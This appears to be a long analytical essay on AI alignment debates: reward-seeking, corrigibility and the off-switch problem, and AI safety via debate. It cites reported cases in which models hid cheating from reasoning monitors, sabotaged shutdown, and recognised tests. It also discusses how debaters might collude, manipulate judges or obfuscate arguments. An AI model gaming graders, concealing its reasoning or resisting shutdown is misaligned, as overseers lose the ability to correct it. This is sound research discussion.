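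These results count against the simple version of "train for X, get X". They also complicate Christiano's position in 2022, when he agreed that training on a reward does not generally produce a model that wants reward. But they don't show what the model ultimately wanted late in training. It might have pursued high scores for their own sake, or because high scores protect some other aim from correction, and the tests don't distinguish these motives. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* rejects the reassuring view that o3 at this stage merely wanted reward, and concludes that "we can't tell what it is". The tests also mostly covered coding, where the pressure to please graders is probably strongest, and a released model goes through safety training that these versions lacked.

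A reward-seeking model would suit one part of Christiano's plan, the random audits with large penalties, which deter a model only if it cares about the penalties. But the engineer who splits up her question about the water plants also needs copies with no systematic tendency to mislead her. Copies that had learned to seek high grades would tell her whatever they expected to score well, so all ten would err in the same direction.

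### Which traits training favours

There is some reason to expect varied training to favor the strategy of working out what the grader wants, even though it also gives a model more chances to learn what its developers really want. Suppose a training run has 100,000 episodes. A habit that helps with only one kind of task gets 10,000 episodes of practice if the run is divided evenly among ten kinds, but only ten episodes if it is divided among 10,000. The strategy of working out what the grader wants gets practice in all 100,000 episodes in either case.

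*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end even if it is very rare at the start. The threshold for dominance is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in reward-seeking's starting frequency multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework. It measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the researchers checked it on real training runs. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This is worrying because, according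 to Lambert, developers now train models in about a million environments. The rising trend in o3 is consistent with the prediction, but Højmark and colleagues did not vary the number of environments, so they did not test it.

### When the penalty falls on the reasoning

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports something close to Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube example. It put language models in four test environments that each contained a hidden shortcut, such as behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test, or altering a score that the model could access. In some cases the model's ordinary performance stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common, so a developer who watched only that performance would not have noticed a problem.

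An overseer who can read the model's reasoning might do better, but only if training doesn't make that reasoning unreliable as evidence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During the run, terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of its cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair measure of how often it cheated, the amount of unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled.

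In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, so the penalty itself probably caused the drop. In a sense this model did learn X, since the penalty depended on what the reasoning said and the model learned to say less. The mistake was in the training signal, so the case is weak evidence that models develop aims of their own. It is better evidence for Christiano's warning that training against the failures an overseer can see may leave the ones it can't. His plan needs the overseer both to look inside the model and to reward it, and Google's accident shows how easily the rewards can undermine the inspection.

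### Training for good behaviour directly

The most encouraging recent evidence comes from OpenAI, where Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model directly for good behaviour. According to OpenAI, they wrote realistic conversations about health, law, education and other subjects that made it hard to maintain traits such as honesty, humility and openness to correction. A small amount of this training improved the model's results on more than 80% of over 50 independent alignment benchmarks. We would not expect good behaviour to spread so widely if squiggles dominated everything that training produced.

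But a model that wanted good grades could also learn to do well on alignment benchmarks, since most of them make it fairly clear which answer a grader would prefer. Højmark and colleagues warn that high scores may therefore not distinguish an aligned model from a reward-seeking one. A stronger test would be to convince a model trained this way that its grader rewards dishonesty, and see whether it stays honest.

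## Whether willingness to be corrected is easy to train

Christiano hoped training would make a model willing to accept correction, though he did not expect it to give the model exactly the aims its operators wanted. He reasoned that such a model could help its operators fix its other flaws. His inductive argument depends on this willingness surviving every round of training, but Yudkowsky expected it to disappear as the model became more capable.

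### The ravine and the balance beam

*Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) uses the term broadly. A corrigible system helps its operators find out whether they built the right AI, keeps them informed, leaves them in control of their resources, and makes sure that later systems do the same. Christiano thought a system would do all this if it cared about its overseer's short-term preferences, since people want machines they can correct. It would turn off when the overseer pressed a button simply because the overseer wanted it off.

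Christiano also thought willingness to be corrected was easy to learn, because a system can predict that people dislike being lied to, or want a robot to stop when they press the off button, long before it has an accurate picture of human values. Yudkowsky suspected that this only seems easy to humans. Christiano answered that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is objectively easier than devising a plan that misleads them, and that a smarter system should be better at predicting its overseer.

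Suppose the engineer's model has a slightly wrong idea of what she wants for the town's water supply. If the model simply pursues that idea, it will build successors that share the mistake. A corrigible model takes into account that she would want any mistake fixed, even one it can't identify, so it tries to build successors closer to what she wants. As a rough illustration, if the mistake were a single number and each generation halved it, less than a thousandth would remain after ten generations. If each generation instead increased it by a tenth, it would grow about 2.6-fold.

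Christiano argued that willingness to be corrected has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that systems with many different starting errors would all drift towards an acceptable result. He compared these systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, who tends to slide back to the path after a stumble, unlike someone on a balance beam. Sharing people's values is more like the balance beam, since a system that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values becomes an adversary as soon as those values differ slightly.

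A reader of Zhu's FAQ suspected that the broad basin contained systems that only seemed corrigible. Such a system might spend 99% of its thought on doing what a corrigible system would do and 1% on looking for a chance to betray its operators. Christiano replied that this system was outside the basin. The basin protects against small errors that gradually grow, but adversarial training and inspection would still have to catch sudden betrayals. He had already granted in 2017 that corrigibility learned from examples can't make up for failures in the learning itself. The claim therefore covers only what happens to a system that is already roughly corrigible, and leaves open how to get one.

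### A mind that believes 51 is prime

Yudkowsky agreed that corrigibility probably had a simple core, meaning that a complete description of it would be shorter than one of human values. Christiano thought this matched his own intuition that corrigible behaviour is easy to learn. He gave only about even odds that anyone could state a clean concept of corrigibility in advance, but he didn't think he needed one, and later compared this to designing a sail without a complete definition of wind.

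But a trait can have a short description and still be very hard to train. In his comments on Zhu's FAQ, Yudkowsky called deference "anti-natural" and illustrated this with an imagined superintelligence that believes 51 is a prime number. It acts on this belief even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. It never doubts the belief or learns to isolate it from the rest of its reasoning, and it is otherwise as capable as any other superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought such a mind was possible and might be fairly simple to describe.

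A mind that believes 51 is prime would be hard to produce, because 51 is 3 × 17. As the mind got better at arithmetic, it would keep running into this fact, for instance whenever it arranged 51 objects in three equal rows. Its designers would have to stop every ordinary improvement in its reasoning from leading it to conclude that 51 is not prime. Yudkowsky thought they would be very unlikely to manage this by training it on people's guesses about how a mind with that belief would behave.

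Yudkowsky thought deference was hard to maintain for a similar reason. An AI with its own way of judging outcomes will keep finding cases in which letting people overrule it leads to a worse outcome by that standard. Human values are hard to give to an AI because nothing in the world gives it a reason to prefer them to other values, so its designers have to supply the information about which values to hold. But once an AI has a set of values, becoming smarter gives it no reason to drop them. He thought that becoming smarter would, however, give an AI reasons to drop deference.

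Yudkowsky's other example was a person brought up to defer to aliens who eat babies. He could imagine this working for someone of average intelligence, but found it much harder to imagine if that person became vastly more intelligent, understood exactly how the aliens worked, and could rewrite their own mind.

One commenter objected that better reasoning destroys false beliefs, but deference need not rest on one. Someone who values letting other people run their own lives isn't making a mistake like thinking that 51 is prime, and might keep that value however clever they became. This is a good objection to the arithmetic example, which explains what Yudkowsky meant by "anti-natural" but gives little reason to think that deference is anti-natural.

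His better argument is that the ability to get around obstacles is useful for almost any task, and people who want to interrupt the task are obstacles too. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the log of their conversation in November 2021, Yudkowsky pointed to an example from Soares, in which a planner that works out how to get a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it will also see a reason to stop people from filling the room with fog.

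### Two things called corrigibility

Shah and Yudkowsky found during that conversation that they meant different things by "corrigibility". Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group where Shah had worked, already distinguished "MIRI corrigibility" from "Paul corrigibility". In the sense Shah associated with Paul Christiano, a corrigible system helps its operator in ways the operator would approve of, which includes learning what the operator wants. In MIRI's sense, a corrigible system lets people shut it down or change it even when it calculates that they are making a mistake. Yudkowsky, who had introduced the concept, wanted a system that would not try to kill its makers even if they had built it slightly wrong.

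A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) system tries to satisfy a person's goals without knowing what they are, using the person's behaviour as evidence. While it is uncertain, it has good reason to ask questions and avoid irreversible actions. Shah took this as evidence that a system can plan effectively and still accept many kinds of correction.

Yudkowsky replied that he would behave the same way if he woke up in an alien world, and that he was not corrigible. Once a CIRL system has learned all it can from people, it ignores their protests because they contain no new information. As Soares put it, the system does not accept corrections when "old and strong". This does no harm if the system has inferred people's goals correctly, but if its method of inference was faulty, nobody can fix it.

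Christiano had made much the same criticism of CIRL in 2017, so the two camps were closer on this point than their labels suggest. When Yudkowsky looked at Christiano's essay during the conversation, he thought Christiano was using the word "corrigibility" roughly as he did. By the next day Shah had concluded that everyone had similar behaviour in mind but wanted it for different reasons. He thought MIRI wanted a way to survive mistakes, while others wanted a way to home in on what people value.

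The distinction does remove one disagreement. If designers give an AI some other goal and then try to make it tolerate an off switch, the switch interferes with that goal. Christiano instead wanted the AI's basic motivation to be doing what the overseer would approve of, so there would be no separate goal for the switch to interfere with.

Whichever meaning of corrigibility they chose, the two sides disagreed about whether it would carry over from situations in which an AI is too weak to do damage to those in which it is powerful. Yudkowsky told Shah, "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail". Soares argued that almost every problem an AI faces rewards good planning, so training constantly teaches planning, but the problems contain little information about which values the AI should have. Shah answered that text on the internet contains a great deal of information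 about human values, and that human feedback trains a model on them fairly directly. He did not claim that this would be safe. But a robot that learns to drive using only blue cars will probably be able to drive red ones, and he saw no overwhelming reason to expect corrigibility to generalize less well.

Christiano said his scheme did not depend on this kind of carry-over, because he planned to keep training the model on the new situations it met. He was more interested in how much larger a model would have to be to act corrigibly on every input while also doing its job well. If the increase were small, corrigibility would take little extra compute, but nobody had measured the increase.

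### The button that nobody could design

In 2025, MIRI restated its case in online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints the relevant parts, which describe MIRI's attempts to design an AI with an off switch that works.

Let *U*₁ be a score for how well the AI follows its instructions, and *U*₂ a score for how cleanly it shuts down. Pressing a button should switch the AI from maximising *U*₁ to maximising *U*₂. But an AI that cares only about *U*₁ has a reason to keep people away from the button, or to delete the code that makes it work. The obvious repair is to give the AI one combined score:

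*V* = *U*₁ if nobody has pressed the button, and *V* = *U*₂ if somebody has

The AI now has no reason to delete the code, but it has a reason to control whether the button is pressed. If it expects 10 points from following instructions and 6 from shutting down, it gains by stopping people from pressing the button. If the numbers are the other way round, it gains by frightening someone into pressing it. Its designers could rescale the scores so that it expects 10 points either way, but the two stay equal only until its expectations change. If a setback lowers the score it expects from following instructions to 7, the AI can gain 3 points by getting someone to shut it down.

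A further repair turned out to be equivalent to making the AI believe that nobody could ever press the button. Such an AI would have an incentive to terrify its user into pressing the button after every setback. Because it believes a press is impossible, it would wrongly conclude that setbacks which always lead to one can't happen.

MIRI ran workshops on corrigibility with mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and nobody had a really good idea. In the 2021 conversation, Soares said that MIRI had hoped, and failed, to show that the tension between corrigibility and good planning was only superficial. According to the 2025 material, trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will probably ruin one quality or both, though the world has put far less effort into this problem than into string theory.

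Christiano had already answered part of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He wrote that MIRI's failure to find a formula was "not much evidence" that corrigibility was unworkable, because few people had tried and he doubted that MIRI could solve most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely.

Several readers of the 2025 material objected to its assumptions. MIRI's mathematics describes an agent that ranks all possible outcomes consistently and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. Jan Kulveit and others argued that people, companies and language models don't behave this way, partly because thinking takes resources. A defender of MIRI replied that this was still the best available theory of rational agents. That is a reason to take the theory's warnings seriously, but not to be very confident about systems it describes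 badly.

Another reader complained that MIRI counted its successful predictions and ignored its failed ones. MIRI's 2025 material cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, and presents this as what well-informed people had long predicted. According to this reader, later research found that other models of about the same ability did not resist. If so, the behaviour may depend more on the details of a model's training than on a tendency that grows with intelligence. Someone else replied that recent models can recognise an artificial test, so neither result shows how they would act when their actions had real consequences.

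Max Harms, who has written at length on corrigibility, proposes making it an AI's only goal. Such an AI would have no other goal for correction to interfere with, and a nearly corrigible version might help its developers make it fully corrigible. One critic replied that an AI with a different goal could behave identically in all its tests, and that nothing in training would distinguish the two. Harms thinks there are theoretical arguments both for expecting a nearly corrigible AI to become more corrigible and for expecting it to become less so, and he does not know which tendency is stronger. The evidence supports his uncertainty better than either side's confidence. The button problem is a real obstacle for designs that combine an ordinary goal with an off switch, but it does not show how strongly planning would undermine corrigibility in an AI that had learned it.

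### Breeding and natural selection

Yudkowsky's comparison with human evolution applies to deference too, since people don't defer to natural selection even now that they understand it.

Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because breeders, like the people who train AI, can deliberately choose which traits to encourage. He thought humans bred for corrigibility and friendliness would quite likely show both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully, he thought it might fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities. His analogy therefore still allows for eventual failure, though perhaps late enough for AI to have helped with the problem.

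A commenter who agreed with most of Christiano's post was "pretty uncertain" how the breeding programme would turn out. A critic of the 2025 book later complained that they had found no response from MIRI to the comparison.

Another commenter suggested that evolution might be a misleading guide because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. On this view, rewards strengthen whatever thoughts led to them, so evolution had no direct way to make people value a concept they lacked. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about obedience, deference and correction before anyone trains it to be corrigible. It could still learn to use those concepts only to predict what its trainers want to see.

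The comparison to breeding also has a weakness. Breeders select animals by watching what they do, and a capable model, unlike a dog, might behave well because it has worked out what its trainers are looking for.

### How far trained dispositions spread

OpenAI found that a little training in good traits improved scores on many alignment benchmarks, which supports Christiano's hope that a model can pick up a general disposition. The more the benchmarks differed from the training, the stronger this support is. Suppose a developer trains a model to advise people who face ethical dilemmas, then tests it on dilemmas in which the model itself must choose. Good behaviour would suggest that a general disposition had carried over, because the model had only given advice in training. If the developer had trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, the same score might show only that it had learned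 to pass the test.

Experiments on shutdown bear more directly on corrigibility, but people disagree about what they show. A reader of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* recalled that Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, had reported a model sabotaging a shutdown mechanism. According to this reader, the researcher Neel Nanda then found that the models were mostly confused about what they were supposed to do. A Palisade employee replied that confusion could not explain everything, because models sometimes subverted shutdown even after explicit instructions about which orders took priority. They did so more often when the instructions were in the developer's prompt instead of the user's, and giving them harder problems made almost no difference.

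If the Palisade researcher is right, these models did not reliably accept shutdown even when told to. But the results don't show whether they were protecting a goal of their own or just trying to finish the task they were given. The second would be a mild version of what Soares described with the laser and the fog.

Another reader of the 2025 material thought that language models had become less corrigible as they grew more capable, but slowly enough for developers to keep up. In a rough model, the reader assumed that each time the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles, the corrigibility training it needs also doubles, while total training grows only by half. After ten doublings, corrigibility's share of the training effort would be (2/1.5)¹⁰ ≈ 18 times as large. The reader thought developers could manage this because they seemed to devote so little effort to corrigibility already.

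These growth rates are guesses, and the same reader put at least a 15% chance on corrigibility getting a lot worse by the time AI could make the economy ten times larger. The reader was more worried about the period after that, because people might no longer understand what the models were doing, and companies would then have less commercial reason to keep them corrigible.

### Tests that models recognise

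Christiano's ravine analogy holds only if somebody notices when a system has strayed. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that repeated testing will quickly remove the visible faults but run "out of fuel" before it reaches the important ones. The essay compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests will reveal leaks and poor handling, but to prepare for the storm the builders also need a theory of how waves, salt and age will strain the hull.

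AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model will change once it has done years of research and helped to redesign itself. The easiest way to remove a fault is to train against examples of it, but this may only teach the model to pass the test instead of correcting the cause. A roughly corrigible model could help developers look for faults, but it too would have to guess how it will change. The essay accepts that each repair improves the odds a little but expects the benefit to level off early. That expectation is based on possible hidden faults its author imagined, not on measurements of how often they occur.

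Testing is even less informative if the model can recognise the test. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* said that recent models can recognise artificial tests, and compared them to actors, whose roles reveal nothing about their own personalities. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily mean a model is hiding anything, since a corrigible model could notice the same clues and behave no differently. But a model that tries to avoid correction would also behave well in a test it recognised, so good results on such a test do little to tell the two apart.

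Developers could try to make their tests more realistic, or look inside the model for signs that its behaviour depends on whether it thinks someone is watching. They could also train the model not to mention its suspicions, but it might remain suspicious without saying so, much as the model in Google's accident kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

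## Debate: whether a judge can rely on what wins

Developers who can't rely on how a model behaves in tests can use a second model to look for faults in its answers. Debate makes this part of training. Irving and colleagues hoped the second model would find faults no human judge could find alone, and that the first would therefore learn to give answers without faults.

The debaters are two copies of the same network, and training reinforces whatever the winner did. Each copy chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to defend something false. A copy may also admit that it doesn't know, but it has to argue successfully that its ignorance is justified. Otherwise, debaters could plead ignorance about everything.

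A debater can win by refuting just one of its opponent's points. This rule keeps debates short, because the two sides can argue only about the weakest point.

### How one checkable claim settles a debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice, one of the debaters, claims there are seven. The judge can add, and can tell whether a single number is prime, but has no time to count them all. Alice therefore has to split her claim in two at each step, and Bob picks the half he thinks is false:

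1. Alice claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second count.
2. She claims one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the second count.
3. She claims one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob disputes the second count.
4. She claims that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob disputes the claim about 15.

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the error somewhere else, but her two counts must add up to the false total she has just claimed, so at least one of them is always false. Each step halves the range, so a lie about the primes up to a billion would take about 30 steps to expose, and the judge would still have to check only one number.

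To see how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program, *H*. By itself, *H* can answer only easy questions. If a model proposes an answer and *H* checks it, the pair can also handle questions like large sudoku puzzles, which are hard to solve but easy to check. These form the class that computer scientists call NP. With a second model raising objections, Alice can win on a question *q* if

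∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

In words, there is an answer *x* such that, for every objection *y* Bob makes, *H* sides with Alice. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If longer questions are allowed more turns, perfect debaters can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

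Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect and people are not programs. The example also makes Bob's task look easy. To know which of Alice's counts is wrong, he must be able to count the primes in any range she names.

Debate does have one clear advantage over amplification, where a person has to think of the right subquestions. The judges in Ought's film-review experiment often failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing, but in a debate the opponent would have had a reason to point it out.

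In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels, then let two debaters take turns choosing which pixels it saw. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar did not have to name a digit at the start, accuracy with the debaters' pixels fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

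What a debater can prove depends on the evidence the judge can see and trust. In the digit experiment, the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, and they could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. The second rule probably explains why the liar did well at passing off a 5 as an 8. The honest debater could have refuted the claim by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have had ink, but that rule prohibited it.

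### What Yudkowsky objected to in 2021

Shah and Yudkowsky discussed debate on 13 November 2021, after Shah asked why a person helped by one AI couldn't supervise another. Yudkowsky wanted a concrete version. Shah suggested starting with debates about mathematical proofs or simple facts, moving on to questions such as whether a minimum wage is a good idea, and finally asking what to do next to carry out a pivotal act. People would judge the reasoning without waiting to see how the plan turned out.

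Yudkowsky asked whether the last stage of a plan might be an instruction to email a DNA sequence to a laboratory and mix the proteins that came back. Shah said it could be. Yudkowsky then supposed that each AI tells its human that the other's plan is murderous, and asked, "now what?" Shah replied that if the debaters' training had generalised perfectly, there should be a large tree of arguments justifying the plan in terms people could understand.

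They never settled whether such a tree would exist, because Yudkowsky expected the scheme to fail earlier. He did not think that models trained on text, then on people's judgements of their text, would learn to reason like a clever engineer before some other kind of AI ended the world. His example was "Living Zero", an imagined successor to DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero that would keep learning as it acted. Even if the text-trained models did learn to reason that well in time, he expected schemes like Christiano's to fail at the distillation step. Shah agreed that a simple text-only version would not be competitive, though he thought it would learn such reasoning eventually.

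Yudkowsky's prediction about text has held up poorly, since a language model has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But he had allowed that fairly small design changes might make a difference, and today's models also learn a great deal from tasks that a program can score, whereas he and Shah were discussing systems trained only on human judgement.

Shah also asked what would go wrong next if the model could reason well and its training "magically" generalised. He concluded that the question made no sense on Yudkowsky's view, and Yudkowsky agreed emphatically. Yudkowsky thought that a model able to predict what scientists write must somehow do science internally, by pursuing goals. Assuming that its training generalised well therefore meant assuming that those goals were harmless, which assumed away the whole problem. On this view, debate comes too late to give the debaters good aims,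 though it might expose a bad plan.

Shah accepted that a model might have the wrong aims but didn't see why this was so likely. He compared the danger to plagiarism, which a student can get away with even under a cleverer teacher, because the student knows where the essay came from. He thought further research on debate, reading models' internals and attacking models could probably deal with the danger.

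### Winning by other means

A reader of the published conversation objected that debaters who plan how to win will probably think of escaping from their computer and hacking the judge or each other, while debaters who don't plan won't be capable of anything pivotal. Shah replied that people are very capable without trying to win arguments by taking over the world. The reader then withdrew the dilemma as too stark, because a debater might try to win while keeping to the spirit of the rules.

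The reader still thought the simplest form of debate was more than 50% likely to produce a destructive motive, because training would reward winning but give a debater no reason to like or dislike taking over the world for its own sake. The debater would judge a takeover only by whether it brought more of whatever it had learned to want. Shah put the chance of disaster in his own scenario at perhaps 30%, though he called the figure very unstable. He didn't think they disagreed much, and neither knew of a plan that justified confidence.

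Another participant pointed out that trying to win is a matter of degree, from making an angry retort to considering every possible means. Shah agreed, but thought AI might get better at finding good arguments without considering a much wider range of plans. Someone else objected that people already plan in this moderate way, and none of them can do what Shah's scenario requires, such as setting up a stable system for governing AI. Shah agreed that a single person reasoning at a human level couldn't do this. But many fast copies of such a reasoner might still be able to, so the objection does not restore the dilemma.

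The debaters might also cooperate. Shah worried that a clever model could notice that it was playing against a copy of itself and decide not to compete. In his June 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky imagined one AI designing tiny machines while another, with different goals, checked the design. The first could hide code in the design that would create a new superintelligence, which would divide the universe between the two AIs. If the checker were clever enough to find the code, it would gain by approving the design.

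Christiano answered in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that debate need not depend on the debaters' incentives. He argued that developers can keep training until they find a model that raises compelling objections, and that a model that lets bad proposals through will lose. He also doubted that early AI systems could make deals by reading each other's code, because the systems would be too messy to understand except by watching their behavior.

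This is a good answer to the idea that debaters would collude throughout training. It is weaker against a model that criticises well in every training debate and holds back only on the one design that matters, because training would never penalise that.

Yudkowsky also expected any AI capable of a pivotal act to be very good at manipulating people. Christiano thought AI might become superhuman at research and development before it did at persuasion, or around the same time, because developers would train it mainly for research and give it tools and collaborators for that work. But debate trains AIs to persuade people, so his argument is less reassuring about debaters than about other systems.

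Irving and colleagues considered manipulation in 2018. They thought a single short statement was unlikely to take control of a person's mind, and that if a debater tried to do it over several statements, its opponent could win by pointing this out. They gave the same answer for a debater that tried to hack the software so that both sides would win every time. But in both cases they worried that if debate was safe only because the debaters had stayed honest throughout training, it probably would not recover from a sudden large attempt to cheat.

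### Flaws that nobody can find

The most damaging objection to the original design came from people working on debate. In December 2020, Beth Barnes, who had written up progress on debate with Christiano that February, described the obfuscated arguments problem in a post. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard subclaims so that both sides know one subclaim is false but neither can tell which. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still cites the post.

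Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain this with another example about primes. Alice claims that a very long number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number has factors, but they don't know what the factors are, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one.

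Bob knows that she is lying but has to guess which range to dispute. She then divides that range into ten more, and he has to guess again. The chance that his chosen range contains a particular factor falls tenfold with each round, so he will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim and lose. In this case the judge could run the quick test too, but harder questions may have no such test.

Changing the judge's instructions does not solve the problem. If Bob loses whenever he fails to find the flaw, Alice can win with a false argument. If he can win by insisting that there is a flaw somewhere, he can defeat any long argument, including a sound one. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments arose naturally in the earlier experiments.

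Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, had already dealt with a related weakness. In the original theory, an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real debater could do. Their new designs require only a manageable number of steps from an honest debater, even if its opponent can use exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a large computer program, this would mean fully documenting how and why every piece works, and Bob could no longer go straight to the one doubtful line.

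### Betting on the subclaims

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. He no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and in the last round a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice scores only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the larger the error, the more she scores.

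Suppose she has made ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so he rejects her argument as a whole. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If we could check it at once, she would gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 points once, for an average of

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

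Alice has gained nothing by obfuscating. But if all ten subclaims were true and Bob still said 90%, she would gain 0.1 points every time. Bob can't safely dismiss a sound argument, because the available points increase each round and an honest Alice can eventually win back more than she lost.

Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice without knowing which subclaims are true, as long as he has estimates that she can't tell apart from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can find these estimates by repeatedly practising against her.

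The honest side's guarantee depends on two main assumptions. The first is that some available model can correctly answer every question that comes up in the honest argument. The second, called stability, is that the conclusion does not depend too delicately on any of its parts. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where a smaller ρ means a sturdier argument.

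If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, which gives ρ = 4. An argument that fails if any one of its ten parts is wrong has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each part could make the chance of at least one mistake as high as 100%.

The difference grows quickly with depth. Over *d* levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least

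1 / ρ*ᵈ*⁺¹

With six levels, this is about one in 16,000 for ρ = 4 and one in ten million for ρ = 10. Splitting a claim into ten parts at each of six levels produces a million pieces, so with ρ = 10 the protocol would offer little advantage over checking the whole argument. The bound on Bob's effort also contains a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims per round, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. These figures come from bounds in a proof, not measurements, but they suggest real debates would have to split claims into very few parts at a time.

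If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects even a correct answer. Developers would notice, because the prover's average reward would fall below a known level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. To make a stable argument in code review, Alice would have to supply enough tests to make her program look sound even if Bob doubted each test a little. Science and law often combine evidence in this way. But if any one of a hundred parts could ruin an untried machine, there may be no stable argument for the plan to build it.

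This answers the form of obfuscation that Barnes described, although an early version contained an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors found and fixed. But when both assumptions hold, it guarantees only that the share of wrong answers, over questions like those used in training, stays below a chosen limit. If that limit is 0.5%, up to five answers in a thousand may be wrong, and the theorem doesn't ensure that those are harmless. Christiano's plan needed training that rules out catastrophic failures altogether, so it would still have needed other safeguards.

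### Whether checking is easier than producing

Yudkowsky's 2022 list also contains a broader argument, which would apply even if debaters never obfuscated. In his view, an AI that did something pivotal that people can't already do would draw on knowledge they lack, so they could not work out all the consequences of its plan. If they could, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field. He compared them to someone in the thirteenth century who could study every part of a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air comes out.

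In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano called this argument "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that in virtually every field of research and development, checking is "much, much easier" than producing. For example, a person who could never have invented the air conditioner can check that it works by turning it on and feeling the cold air.

But feeling the cold air shows only that the machine cools the room, and Yudkowsky was worried that the design might also do something hidden. In most research, designs fail by accident, and engineers can usually test them and try again. That experience is less useful for judging designs made by a system that is trying to hide a fault.

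Christiano recognised such dangers himself. A footnote to the same post lists difficulties he thought Yudkowsky's list had treated less thoroughly or left out. One is that an AI might tamper with its sensors in ways people would not recognise even after examining its plans for a very long time. Another is that it is "very hard to even set up games for which no strategy can outperform honesty". Debate, which Christiano helped invent, has to be such a game.

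His general claim is still useful, because in a debate the judge has to check only one objection instead of the whole plan, and an opponent about as capable as the planner looks for that objection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a reviewer who challenges a long piece of code by following one disputed function to a library it uses. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the working system has a different version installed. A person can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

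People can sometimes judge a step even when they don't know what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in which both debaters accept that an object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that the functor and its left adjoint are both unique. Someone with only basic mathematics can conclude that the object must be unique, so a debater who denies it loses. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and they doubted that it would extend to concepts that experts use without being able to define them.

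I think Christiano is right that people can check many things they could not have produced, and Yudkowsky is right that this doesn't make it safe to act on a hostile AI's plans. Debate can make it safe only if the opposing debater can find the fault in a plan and reduce it to something the judge can check.

### What happened with real judges

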